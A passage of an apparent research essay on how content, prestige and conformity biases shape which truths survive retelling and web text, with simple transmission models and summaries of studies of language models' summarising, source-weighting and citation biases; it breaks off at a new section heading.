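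Neither analysis establishes why. In a 2019 study summarised by Stubbersfield, Acerbi looked for the usual content biases in online misinformation. Negative content was common in the false articles. Threats appeared less often than social information and celebrities, though they were more frequent in political pieces, and counterintuitive content was rare. A French Facebook page notorious for health misinformation had a similar mixture, with social information in more than half of its posts and a threat in only 27.8 percent. These findings describe what false stories contain, but showing that these features made the stories spread would require a comparison with otherwise similar stories that lack them.

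Headline tests come closer to doing that, because an editor can show different readers different headlines for the same article. The website Upworthy did this thousands of times. Claire Robertson and colleagues analysed about 105,000 of its headlines in *Negativity drives online news consumption* (2023), and found that each additional negative word in a headline of average length raised the share of readers who clicked by 2.3 percent. The effect on a single click is small, and the study covers what people choose to read, not what they later repeat.

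Studies of what people share disagree about whether negative material has an advantage. Stubbersfield cites some that found an advantage for negative tweets about politics, climate change and electoral conspiracy theories, and others that found people shared positive news more, particularly on Facebook. In one study, negative tweets spread faster while positive ones reached more people. There is much better evidence that emotional material does well than that negative material does.

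### How a small bias adds up

Even a small preference can matter if it acts on every copy. Suppose that a true version of a claim and a false one compete, and that the true version makes up a share p of the copies. In each round, people pass on the true version at 1 − s times the rate of its rival, so that s measures its disadvantage. After one round there are p(1 − s) true copies for every 1 − p false ones. Together they add up to 1 − sp, and the new share of the truth is

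p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − sp)

The false share is (1 − p) / (1 − sp). Dividing the first by the second cancels the denominators and leaves the odds:

p′ / (1 − p′) = (1 − s) × p / (1 − p)

So the odds in favour of the truth shrink by the same factor, 1 − s, in every round. If a truth starts with 90 percent of the copies, or odds of nine to one, and s is 0.1, its odds after 20 rounds are 9 × 0.9²⁰, or about 1.09, which is a share of 52 percent. After 40 rounds its share is about 12 percent, though it never falls by more than about three percentage points in a single round.

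Now add correction. After each round of copying, suppose that somebody checks the claim and a fraction c of the false copies become true:

p′ = [p(1 − s) + c(1 − p)] / (1 − sp)

The share stops changing when p′ equals p. Setting them equal and multiplying out gives

sp(1 − p) = c(1 − p)

The left side is the loss from bias and the right side is the gain from correction. They are equal when p = 1 or p = c/s. If c is at least as large as s, all the copies eventually become true. If c is smaller, the true share settles at c/s, unless every copy is already true, in which case the share stays at 1 until somebody introduces a false copy. With s at 0.1 and c at 0.05, the true share settles at half, but slowly. A share that starts at 90 percent is still 79 percent after 20 rounds.

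A truth's long-run share depends on the ratio of correction to bias. A tiny bias can halve the share of a truth that almost nobody checks, but even a strong bias does little harm if people check the truth all the time.

Both s and c are hard to estimate. Taken literally, the 70 percent advantage on Twitter would mean an s of about 0.4, but the true and false stories in that sample were mostly about different things, so they did not compete as answers to the same question. There is even less evidence on c. Jagiello and Hills (2018) gave people balanced information about a risk and had them pass it along chains. The messages grew more negative as they travelled, and showing some participants the original balanced text again did not reduce the bias.

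The model also replaces every copy in each round, whereas the web keeps many of its old pages. If an archive held the same number of copies from the start and from each of the 20 rounds in the first example, 74 percent of them would be true, compared with 52 percent of the newest copies. A corpus that covers many years therefore lags behind what people currently repeat, and in this case more of it is true as a result. On the other hand, the model leaves out cases where retellers alter a truth, as when an ambiguous man with a bag becomes a thief.

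### Which truths probably lose

What follows is an inference from the kinds of content that did well in the experiments above. None of those experiments paired true claims with false rivals and counted how many of each survived retelling.

The size of a small risk is the strongest candidate for a truth that gets lost in retelling. "This dye can burn your scalp" and "this dye burns about one scalp in 50,000" can both be true, but readers need the number to judge whether to worry. In Blaine and Boyer's study, the likelihood of the threat had little effect on whether volunteers passed on the warning.

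Base rates, meaning how common something is overall, lack almost everything that helps a claim survive retelling. "The train is on time 19 days in 20" describes no threat and no interaction between people. It also depends on a number, and numbers are easily lost. When Ghafouri and Ferrara had a language model repeatedly retell a news article, half of the percentages were gone within about three retellings.

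Gradual improvement is also hard to retell. If factory accidents fall by 3 percent a year for 20 years, the yearly number drops by nearly half, but there is no single event to report, as there is when a factory explodes and people are hurt. The psychologist Thomas Hills (2018) argues that selection for negative information crowds out information about benefits, and he counts this among several dangers of having too much information to choose from. His argument fits the chain experiments well, but I know of none that tested slow progress against sudden disaster.

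Qualified findings are probably retold less often than blunter versions of them. "This helps some patients with the milder form of the illness" competes with "this works" and "this is useless". The stereotype experiments suggest one reason, which is that people trying to be understood leave out whatever complicates the picture. Reports that a treatment does nothing spread even less well, because "it made no difference" describes neither a threat nor a benefit. Doctors practised bloodletting for centuries, although it harmed most of the patients who received it. In one experiment that Acerbi cites, short accounts of bloodletting survived retelling better than accounts of an alternative treatment.

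Content bias also helps many truths spread. Parents will quickly pass on a safety recall for a child's car seat because it is negative, threatening and about other people's children. When the bias favours some accurate reports over others, the resulting text is still true but gives some events too much weight, as with the plane crashes that got thousands of mentions each. The bias can leave the truth outnumbered only when it favours one of several rival answers to the same question.

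### The case that people are pickier than this

The psychologist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much less gullible than stories about misinformation suggest. People compare what they hear with what they already believe, and consider whether the speaker is competent and means well. He calls this open vigilance. If he is right, implausible falsehoods are at a disadvantage, and s may be negative for many claims, which means the true version has the advantage.

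Data on sharing give this some support. Sacha Altay, Emma de Araujo and Mercier asked people to rate news stories for accuracy and for how interesting they would be if true. Participants rated the false stories as less accurate but more interesting if true, and both qualities made them more willing to share. Doubt therefore makes people less willing to share a story, but a very interesting story can overcome that. Stubbersfield notes that reputation matters too, since people may enjoy a sensational story in private but not want others to see them sharing it. Acerbi points out that false news has had a limited reach online despite its attractive content, and suggests that this may be partly because content biases are weaker in sharing than in retelling. In his own experiments, the attractive version won in two out of three cases of retelling, but only two out of six cases of sharing.

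People also copy what works. A gardener who tries eggshells and still loses her lettuces to slugs has some reason to stop recommending eggshells, and in the model her disappointment counts towards c. Copying what works filters out bad advice most effectively where failure is quick and obvious. It hardly helps with cold remedies, since colds go away by themselves.

These are good reasons to think that most people's beliefs are more accurate than the rumours they pass on. But a training corpus contains what people pass on. Mercier himself stresses that people often repeat things without believing them firmly enough to act on them, and a post written half as a joke enters the corpus in the same form as one its author firmly believed. Vigilance improves the corpus only if it stops people from posting rumours or leads them to post their doubts too.

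### What ChatGPT kept in 2023

If people leave their content biases in text, a model trained on that text might pick them up. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, tested this on the version of ChatGPT that was public in January 2023. They preregistered five experiments, publishing their predictions and methods in advance. Their material came from earlier work with people, including the flight to Australia, the student's affair and the running shoes. In most of the experiments, they asked ChatGPT to summarise a story, make it shorter and omit information if necessary. They then gave it its own summary with the same request, and repeated this once more. They ran five of these three-step chains for each experiment.

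The effect sizes below are estimated differences in the proportion of material that ChatGPT kept, in percentage points.

| ChatGPT kept more of | than of | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Details that fit gender stereotypes | Details that clash with them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative and neutral statements | 52 |
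| Negative statements without a threat | Neutral statements | 7 |
| Negative, social and biologically counterintuitive content | Other content in two invented myths | 8 |

ChatGPT also tended to resolve the ambiguous events negatively, as people had done. All the differences were statistically significant, but five chains on the same story are close to five repeats of the same measurement, because ChatGPT gave similar summaries each time and most of the change happened in the first step. The results are good evidence of what that model did with those stories and weaker evidence of what it would have done with others.

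ChatGPT's results differed from the human results in two ways. People retained everyday social information about as well as gossip, whereas ChatGPT kept clearly more of the gossip. People also favoured details that clashed with stereotypes at first, while ChatGPT favoured details that fit them from the first summary onward. Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that the second difference reflects a different mechanism. A person's memory and wish to be understood can favour opposite kinds of detail, but a model's bias, they write, "can only be a product of its training material". They conclude that stereotyped, negative, social and threatening content is widespread in ChatGPT's training text.

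They did not examine that text, and their experiments alone cannot support the conclusion. OpenAI had already trained ChatGPT on people's ratings of its answers before releasing it, so the preference for gossip might have come from the raters. The model could also have learned how people summarise from headlines and plot synopses, even if gossip is not especially common in the corpus as a whole. Or ChatGPT may have kept the details that were most relevant. An affair with a professor matters more to a story than the weather does, and a friend who is about to buy running shoes would rather hear about sprained ankles than about the strap's design process. A careful human editor with no bias towards gossip or threats might have kept the same details.

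Later work gives further reasons for caution in inferring a bias in the training text from a bias in a model's output. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, told ChatGPT-4o and the Chinese model Qwen what other people had done, in situations where the behaviour plainly did not reveal what those people preferred. The models still treated it as a sign of preference and leaned towards the same option. A model can therefore make a biased choice from reports that contain no biased preference. Yechiam and Tarabeih add that models may also imitate biases described in their training text, so that papers on human bias become "self-fulfilling prophecies". The stories that Acerbi and Stubbersfield used came from published papers, some of them more than 15 years old, so ChatGPT may have been trained on both the stories and the results. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human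 Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes another bias that models are unlikely to have learned from their training text, a preference for text written by models.

The direction of the bias also varies. UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users* describes tests of six models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, a close relative of the ChatGPT of early 2023. According to Quirk's *Chatbots introduce positive bias to review summaries*, the models' summaries of product reviews were more positive than the originals, and people who read the summaries were 32 percent more likely to buy. Ghafouri and Ferrara had Gemini 3.0 Flash relay five versions of a post about changing jobs, each written in a different emotion. After 100 steps, 96 percent of the anxious posts still read as anxious. When they then asked the model to share the result with a human reader, only 27 percent still read as anxious,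 and more than half had become hopeful.

Neither study repeats the design from 2023. Changing the tone of a post is different from choosing which events to keep, and a model could change the tone while still favouring bad news when it selects events. But a single change of instruction shifted the anxious posts further than 100 rounds of relaying had, even though the training text was the same throughout. A model's summaries depend so much on the instructions that they are a poor measure of its training text.

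A better test would have a model retell the original stories before and after post-training. If the model already kept the gossip and dropped the weather before post-training, the raters could not be the cause. Researchers would still need to count what is in the corpus to tell whether people had written more gossip or had only shown the model that gossip is the part to keep.

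## Prestige bias and truths from low-status sources

How far a claim spreads also depends on who makes it. People listen more to those whom others respect, and online that attention brings links, citations and press coverage, which add text. This helps true claims spread when the respected people know more about the subject. When they don't, accurate reports from low-status people can become scarce, and a language model may learn to discount such people too.

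### Why people copy the respected

In *The evolution of prestige* (2001), the anthropologists Joseph Henrich and Francisco Gil-White tried to explain why people defer to somebody who has no power to make them. Suppose a young man wants to learn from the best hunter in camp. Game is scattered and luck matters, so he learns little from a week of watching who brings home meat. Older members of the group have watched for years, and they help one man, listen to him and give way to him, partly to stay close and learn from him. The young man can skip the years of watching and copy the man they defer to.

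A novice who learns from a respected hunter can't tell which of the hunter's habits matter, so he may copy the way the hunter makes bows, the hours he sleeps and his lucky charm. For this reason, Henrich and Gil-White expected respected people to have influence outside the field that earned them respect. The strategy works only if status tracks actual skill in the domain, as Jiménez and Mesoudi (2019) stress in *Prestige-biased social learning*, their review of later research.

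The evidence that prestige tracks skill or knowledge is mixed. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, men with a reputation for hunting shot more accurately, pulled harder on a bow and knew more animal calls, though their eyesight was no better. Among the Tsimane of Bolivia, one study found that better hunters got more respect. Another found no significant link between knowledge of medicinal plants and being named as important for one's personal qualities, but it counted the most common answer as correct, so a healer who rightly disagreed with his neighbours would have scored lower. Studies in Fiji asked people whom they considered knowledgeable, which is close to asking about prestige again.

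People sometimes follow prestige even when it is useless. In one laboratory game, players designed arrowheads and could see how long others had spent looking at each design. In the last round they could also see the designs' scores, yet they relied on viewing times and scores about equally, even though viewing times were unrelated to success. Jiménez and Mesoudi suggest that the players may have got used to following viewing times in the earlier rounds, when the scores were hidden. They found only one experiment on whether prestige gives people influence outside their own field, and in it young children followed a prestigious adult only within her domain.

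Prestige may also matter less than content. *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which 163 British and American adults heard two invented creation stories, one in a prestigious English accent and the other in a less prestigious regional accent. They retold each story after a distracting task. The prestigious accent raised the odds of recalling a statement by 16 percent. Information about survival raised them by 86 percent, and things that break the rules of biology multiplied them by 7.6. An accent is a weak sign of prestige, so a famous scientist might have had a larger effect.

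The accent made a clear difference only to everyday social information and to plain statements with none of the attractive content Berl and colleagues were studying. If the same is true of writing, base rates and other dull truths depend more than gossip does on a respected teller.

### How standing turns into copies

A well-known person can dominate the web without being any more persuasive than other people. If one reader in a thousand repeats a claim, a post with 200 readers produces 0.2 copies on average, and a post with two million readers produces 2,000.

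Well-known sources also attract attention because they are already well known. Scientists cite papers they have come across, which are mostly papers that others have cited. The sociologist Robert Merton named the resulting concentration of credit the Matthew effect. Search engines treat links as a sign of quality, so a page that many others link to gets more readers, some of whom also link to it. Reporters on deadline call the officials and professors whose names they already have.

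Wikipedia turns some of this into rules. An article's subject must normally have significant coverage in reliable, independent sources, and editors may not add their own unpublished findings. In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct Wikipedia's description of what inspired his novel *The Human Stain*. By his account, an administrator told him that the site needed a secondary source. Roth then published an open letter in *The New Yorker*, which editors could cite. The gardener with the eggshells has no such outlet. Still, these rules surely keep out far more nonsense than truth, and an encyclopedia that anyone can edit could hardly do without them.

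A person's prestige can count several times. A newspaper quotes a professor because of her position, Wikipedia cites the newspaper, and hundreds of sites copy Wikipedia. No one knows how much this changes the make-up of a whole corpus.

First-hand observations by people without standing are probably the most likely to go missing. After Flint, Michigan, began taking its water from the local river in 2014, residents complained of discoloured water and rashes, while officials said the water was safe. In 2015, outside researchers tested the water and found a serious lead problem. The truth about Flint is now well documented on the web, largely because a university team and a local paediatrician investigated. Complaints that nobody with standing investigates rarely leave such a record, so it is hard to say how many of them are true.

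Sound findings in little-cited journals have at least been printed, but few textbooks or news stories repeat them. A corpus may contain one copy of such a finding and hundreds of copies of a famous paper's contrary conclusion. Prestige bias helps errors from high-status sources, because people copy them many times before anyone checks them. Jiménez and Mesoudi cite an experiment in which messages against vaccination spread no better than others, but seemed especially likely to sway people's decisions when they came from doctors. The finding about doctors is tentative because it came from an exploratory analysis.

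### Thirteen models and two conflicting tables

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether language models favour some kinds of source over others, using facts that no model could already know. They took descriptions of fictional people, buildings, products and other things, and changed one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, to make 7,440 pairs of equally plausible but contradictory descriptions. Each of 13 models saw both descriptions in a pair as tables, in both orders, and had to choose between two answers. The models all had downloadable weights and 3 to 72 billion parameters, so they are well behind today's best.

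The researchers first recorded the probability that a model gave to answer A when the tables had no sources, P(A | C). They then attributed each table to an invented source and recorded the probability again, P(A | C′). The source preference is the difference:

SP = P(A | C′) − P(A | C)

If a model gives answer A a probability of 0.50 when no sources are named, and 0.62 when A is attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media account, its preference for the registry is 12 percentage points. Subtracting the probability without sources removes the effect of anything else that made the model favor one answer over the other.

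Every model gave more weight to a claim with a source than to one without. Government agencies ranked highest overall, followed by newspapers, then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. Age, gender and academic titles had weak effects. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models seldom chose it, although the tables didn't show which answer was right. Eleven models still produced the same ranking.

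Repetition reversed that ranking. Schuster and colleagues tested one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways, and measured how much the average preference shifted from its level without repetition.

| Social media claim | Average shift in points | Answer the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 | Social media |
| One table naming both accounts | 6.2 | Government |
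| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 | Social media |

Attributing a single table to two accounts barely affected the models, while showing a table from one account twice led them to favor it. The models responded mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people behind it, even though a second copy from the same account adds no evidence.

An instruction to judge credibility and disregard repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original order. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion parameters. One part of the training penalty, weighted at 80 percent, pushed the copy to answer prompts with a repeated table as the original model had answered them without the repetition. The other part, weighted at 20 percent, kept its answers to ordinary prompts unchanged.

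Combined with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition from 33.2 to 7.2 points in comparisons between a government agency and social media. In comparisons between the agency and a claim with no source, the effect fell from 45.9 to 9.6 points, and the model kept 72.5 percent of its original preference for the agency. The training included neither government nor social media sources, so the fix carried over to new kinds of source. But the researchers tested only one small model, and they acknowledge that in such a simple setting one could just delete the duplicates.

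This evidence concerns sources named in a prompt, as when a chatbot reads search results. It does not show how much a model learned from each source during pretraining, when the text may not include a page's origin. Schuster and colleagues believe the preferences come from human judgements of credibility in the training data. That is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it.

The ranking is also too crude to show which newspaper to trust. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, told them that a particular news site gave a different number, and measured how far their answers moved. The 132 sites varied separately in popularity and reliability. The size of the move barely correlated with either popularity (0.07) or reliability (0.03). Newer and larger models were better at resisting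 claims that would take them further from the truth, but no better at weighing sources.

Part of the trouble is that models make little use of their own ratings of a source's reliability. When Ashkinaze and colleagues had the models rate each site first, the ratings correlated moderately with expert scores (0.41), but the correlation between the models' moves and the sites' actual reliability rose only to 0.09. Explicit instructions to ignore a source don't fully work either. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), an unreliable source that Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to ignore still influenced 24 percent of its summaries when the other source was Reuters.

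### Papers that are already famous

Models also tend to cite work that is already well known. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked references from ten models and found that the real ones had median citation counts between 359 and 1,132, depending on the model, compared with medians of 50 to 100 for their fields. Part of this gap may arise because models have seen famous papers' titles many times and can reproduce them correctly, while the comparison excludes made-up references. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Algaba and colleagues, in which models also favoured prestigious journals and conferences.

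Putting the papers in the prompt largely removes the effect of a model's memory. In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models a research question and asked them to pick the best of ten computer science papers, with abstracts provided. They then swapped the authors, citation counts and places of publication between high-ranking and low-ranking papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The recommendation changed 39.2 percent of the time, ranging from 22.4 percent for GPT-5.4 to 63.2 percent for the small Llama 3.1.

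That figure probably overstates the effect, because models often answer differently when asked the same thing twice, and the researchers did not subtract such changes. The change in which papers the models recommended is better evidence. Top-ranking papers received 52.1 percent of recommendations under their own names and 32.5 percent after the swap, while the share for low-ranking papers rose from 11.8 to 20.2 percent. Yet when Jinadu and colleagues gave elite credentials to middling papers, the models as a group chose those papers only slightly more often than chance, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose them slightly less often than chance. A strong instruction to ignore prestige reduced the share of answers that changed from 44.2 to 31.4 percent. It reduced mentions of prestige in the models' explanations much more, from 31.6 to 7.6 percent, so the explanations are a poor guide to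 what influenced the choice.

Models concentrate their citations on some papers even when prestige is hidden. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?*, Alemohammad, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models random sets of 30 papers with false author names and no citation counts, and let them cite up to ten. The most popular tenth of the papers received between 23.3 and 30.2 percent of each model's citations, compared with 15.6 percent if the models had chosen at random. Models from different companies largely favoured the same papers. Eight human experts, working on some of the same sets, showed no comparable pattern, although one of them did most of the work.

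The models showed the same preference when the abstracts were reworded, and they tended to favour papers on core methods over applied ones. The preference could be a shared judgement about what looks worth citing, or the models may have learned from the citation record what famous papers are usually about. In the second case, removing the names would not remove the effect of fame. Alemohammad and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

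### Learning which sources to believe

A model could in principle learn on its own which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), using code names for famous people. Some training sentences said whom a code name stood for, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra, and each began with one of two random strings that represented a source. Sentences from the first source always agreed with separate questions and answers about the same code name, while sentences from the second never did.

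The researchers then trained the model on new code names from both sources, without any questions and answers. It learned more from the source that had been right before. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it increased with model size. In a more direct test, the model learned better from a third source it had never seen than from the one that had always been right, and this result remains unexplained.

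Real web pages do not begin with such labels, but developers can add them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) put each page's web address before its text during pretraining. This improved models of up to 8 billion parameters, mainly because the addresses identified which pages came from the same source. The improvement does not establish whether such models learn to give more weight to claims from accurate sites.

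Krasheninnikov and colleagues decided in advance which answers counted as correct, but in pretraining a source is useful if it helps predict the rest of the corpus. If thousands of pages recommend eggshells, a careful gardener who reports that they made no difference looks like the second source, which was always wrong.

### When deference is right

Much of this deference is sensible. A civil registry holds the birth certificates, and a newspaper can lose a libel case. Models have also learned some reasonable opinions about particular outlets. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that the credibility they gave eight news outlets correlated with ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a site that assesses publishers. However, the models misjudged some outlets, and the site's ratings are contested.

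Suppose that a newspaper answers 90 percent of yes-or-no questions correctly, a local resident answers 70 percent correctly, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong. The probability that only the newspaper is right is 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, and the probability that only the resident is right is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. Siding with the newspaper is correct in 79 percent of disagreements and rejects the resident's correct answer in the other 21 percent.

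Now suppose the question is whether the resident's own tap water is brown, which she gets right 95 percent of the time. The probability that only the newspaper is right is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045, and the probability that only she is right is 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. Siding with the newspaper is therefore correct in only 32 percent of disagreements. The figures are invented, but they show how a rule that works well on average can fail badly on the subjects that low-status people know best.

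Schuster and colleagues consider trust in institutions generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture institutions and that marginalised people are sometimes more credible than the official view. Their experiment cannot show how often trusting institutions leads to the right answer, because the facts were fictional and neither answer was true. They also mention a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, whereas a model that always ranked newspapers above individuals would have favoured *Pravda*.

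## Conformity, copying and truths held by a minority

People can also repeat a claim because many others already do. This conformity bias would make any truth that few people hold even less common, but there is little good evidence for it outside the laboratory. A more serious problem for web text is that when a large majority of pages agree on a claim, they may trace back to one source.

### Two ways of following a crowd

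In 1985 Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson expressed the difference between copying at random and conforming as a formula. *Model 5*, an online tutorial on modelling cultural change, derives it by assuming that each newcomer meets three random people, who each hold either the true version of a claim or a false one. If all three agree, the newcomer adopts their version. If two hold the true version, a newcomer who copies one of the three at random adopts it with probability 2/3. A conformist adopts it with probability 2/3 + D/3, where D is the strength of conformity, from 0 to 1. If only one holds the true version, the conformist adopts it with probability 1/3 − D/3.

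Let p be the share of people who hold the true version. All three hold it with probability p³, exactly two with probability 3p²(1 − p), and exactly one with probability 3p(1 − p)². Multiplying each of these by the matching chance of adoption and adding the results gives the next share:

p′ = p³ + (2 + D)p²(1 − p) + (1 − D)p(1 − p)²

This simplifies to

p′ = p + Dp(1 − p)(2p − 1)

When D is 0, copying is proportional: p′ equals p, and the share changes only by chance. When D is above 0, the share grows if 2p − 1 is positive, meaning a majority holds the truth, and shrinks if it is negative. With D at 0.5, a truth that 60 percent of people hold moves to 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 62.4 percent, and a truth that 40 percent hold moves to 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.2 = 37.6 percent. After ten rounds, the share holding the second truth is down to about 3 percent.

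The share stays constant only at 0, one half and 1, and any deviation from one half keeps growing. Weak conformity has the same effect more slowly. In a related model in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change*, even a slight exaggeration of the majority's share eventually leaves only the version that was most common at the start.

This is bad for new truths, because every discovery starts with very few believers. When p is close to 0, the formula is approximately p′ = (1 − D)p, so with D at 0.5 a rare truth loses about half its share in every round. If people pass it on r times as often as its rival before they conform, its share grows only when r is greater than 1/(1 − D). With D at 0.1, an advantage of just over 11 percent is enough, but with D at 0.5 people have to pass it on more than twice as often. In the early 1980s most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid. Barry Marshall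 and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium was responsible had a large advantage of this kind, because antibiotics cured patients.

A truth held by a minority can also last in a community where most members believe it. On a forum for gardeners who run trials, conformity would protect the finding that eggshells make no difference. But a training corpus combines that forum with everyone else's garden tips, so contrary claims still outnumber the finding.

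### Whether people exaggerate majorities

The best-known experiments on conformity do not settle whether people follow a majority more often than its share of the group would predict. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch seated volunteers among actors who all gave the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and the volunteers often went along. But Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007) point out in *Conformists and Mavericks* that somebody who goes along with 15 other people about a third of the time is following the majority much less than its share would predict. They add that Asch's volunteers could see the right answer for themselves, so the results reflect both what the volunteers saw and what the group said.

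Their own experiment, with 70 students in Zurich, separated the two. In each round every student chose a red or a blue technology, one of which paid more on average. Some students saw their own earnings and could learn from them. The other 40 saw only how many people in a group of five such learners had picked each colour. Twenty-eight of these 40 said afterwards that they had tended to follow the majority, and their choices fitted the conformist model well, with D at about 0.38. The other 12 hardly responded to the numbers. The more conformist students earned more, because the people they copied were learning which colour was better. The majority was never wrong on average, so the experiment can't show whether the conformists would have stopped copying a bad majority.

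Muthukrishna, Morgan and Henrich (2016), in *The when and who of social learning and conformist transmission*, asked people to pick the longest of two to six lines, showed them what others in the room had picked, and let them answer again for money. Among the 74 participants they analysed, conformity grew stronger as the number of lines increased. This makes sense because 51 percent support is barely above chance with two options but far above it with ten. Muthukrishna and colleagues conclude that conformity is "ubiquitous" and that experiments with two options have underestimated it. Contrary to their prediction, people conformed less when the information about others was less reliable.

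The sceptics mainly object that these participants could freely see everybody's choices on a screen and had little else to go on. Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to infer conformity from a graph of how often people copy a version against how common it is. Conformity produces an S-shaped curve. In *Conformity cannot be identified based on population-level signatures*, Acerbi, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2016) simulated groups of 100 people with no conformity bias, and got S-shaped curves in two ways. In one, everybody copied at random from the same five people. In the other, everybody preferred the same version. *Sigmoidal Acquisition Curves Are Good Indicators of Conformist Transmission* takes the opposite view, but both of those conditions are common online, where a few sites have most of the readers and some claims are more appealing than others.

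Tests in more natural settings have found less conformity. In *Evidence for Weak or Linear Conformity but Not for Hyper-Conformity*, Claidière, Bowler and Whiten (2012) invited zoo visitors to write or draw on cards, and varied how many of the cards already on display had writing on them. The visitors were influenced by what they saw, but were not disproportionately likely to copy the majority.

In another study, groups of eight people invented drawings for ideas such as "soap opera" and, in changing pairs, guessed what each other's drawings meant. Fay, Tamariz and colleagues (2014), in *Human Communication Systems Evolve by Cultural Selection*, fitted a model to the 64 resulting histories. Chance alone could explain 28 percent of them. In most of the best-fitting versions of the model, people reused their own drawings, and 95 percent of the histories fitted best with some preference for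 a particular drawing. Segovia Martín, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Network connectivity dynamics affect the evolution of culturally transmitted variants*, describe this as people keeping what they had until they met something better. In one group, a bar of soap with a musical note began as one of four drawings for "soap opera", and by the fourth round everybody was using it. However, a truer claim is often harder to recognise than a better drawing.

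When people know only the size of a majority, they can clearly adopt its view more often than its share would predict, but someone writing a web page rarely knows how many other pages agree. Proportional copying, in which each view is copied about as often as it appears, is probably a better first guess for web text. It does not drive out minority truths, but it preserves whatever majority exists, including one that arose by accident or was created deliberately.

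### When a majority is good evidence

Following a majority is often wise, for a reason the Marquis de Condorcet worked out in 1785. Suppose eleven sources answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. The probability that exactly k of them are right is C(11, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4¹¹⁻ᵏ, where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k sources out of eleven. Adding this up for k from 6 to 11 gives the probability that the majority is right, which is about 75 percent. More sources can make up for lower accuracy. With 1,001 independent sources that are each right 51 percent of the time, the majority is right about 74 percent of the time.

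This is one reason evolution could have favoured conformity. Henrich and Boyd's *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* builds on an earlier model in which acquiring the most common behaviour is adaptive. For the same reason, the most common version on the web deserves trust on many subjects. Thousands of people have assembled the same bookcase, and if most of them write that the sixth step needs a second pair of hands, it probably does.

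*Copy-the-majority of instances or individuals?* gives two conditions for copying the majority to work well. Each person must do better than chance, and they must decide independently. If each person does worse than chance, the majority is right even less often than one person alone. For example, if eleven independent sources are each right 40 percent of the time, their majority is right only about 25 percent of the time.

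The second condition can fail even if nobody copies anyone else. Gardeners tend to put eggshells down when slugs are at their worst, and slug numbers usually fall after that with or without eggshells. So a thousand gardeners could each watch their own lettuces and make the same mistake, honestly reporting that the eggshells helped.

### Eleven copies of one source

Copying is the more common reason the second condition fails. If ten of the eleven sources repeat the eleventh without checking it, all eleven are right or wrong together, and the majority is right 60 percent of the time. Less copying than this is enough to cause most of the loss in accuracy.

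| How the eleven sources got their answers | Majority is right |
|---|---|
| All eleven independently | 75% |
| Three share one origin, eight independently | 70% |
| Six share one origin, five independently | 60% |
| All eleven share one origin | 60% |

In the third row, the six sources that share an origin always outvote the five independent ones, so the five have no effect on the result.

The difference is even larger when everybody agrees. For someone who starts at even odds, eleven independent sources that all say "yes" multiply the odds by (0.6/0.4)¹¹, or about 86, which makes "yes" about 99 percent likely. Eleven copies of one source multiply the odds by only 1.5, which makes "yes" 60 percent likely. A reader who mistakes the copies for independent sources will be far too confident.

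A copy of a claim adds evidence if the person who made it would have noticed an error. A newspaper that phones a second witness before reprinting a story has added evidence, while a website that automatically republishes a news agency's feed has not, though the two texts may look the same. Counting pages also fails to separate how many people hold a view from how often they express it. The same problem appeared in the previous section, where models favoured a claim that one account had repeated.

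Copied news reports can make one source look like several. In July 2026 Russia's defence ministry announced that its troops had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, and the Russian state outlets TASS and Sputnik both carried the claim. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), a brief from a group that tracks disinformation, calls the claim false. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 about it, the model answered that all the reports it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral Large, asked eight times, sometimes answered that there was no evidence for the claim and sometimes stated it as a fact.

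Scientific citations can do the same over decades. In 1980 *The New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter reporting that addiction was rare among hospital patients who had received narcotics. In 2017 Pamela Leung and colleagues counted 608 later papers that cited the letter. Most used it as evidence that opioids seldom cause addiction, and about 80 percent did not mention that the patients had been in hospital. The letter may well have been accurate about those patients. The false claim that people could take the drugs at home for months with little risk came from hundreds of later authors who cited the letter without mentioning the hospital setting.

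### Repetition by governments

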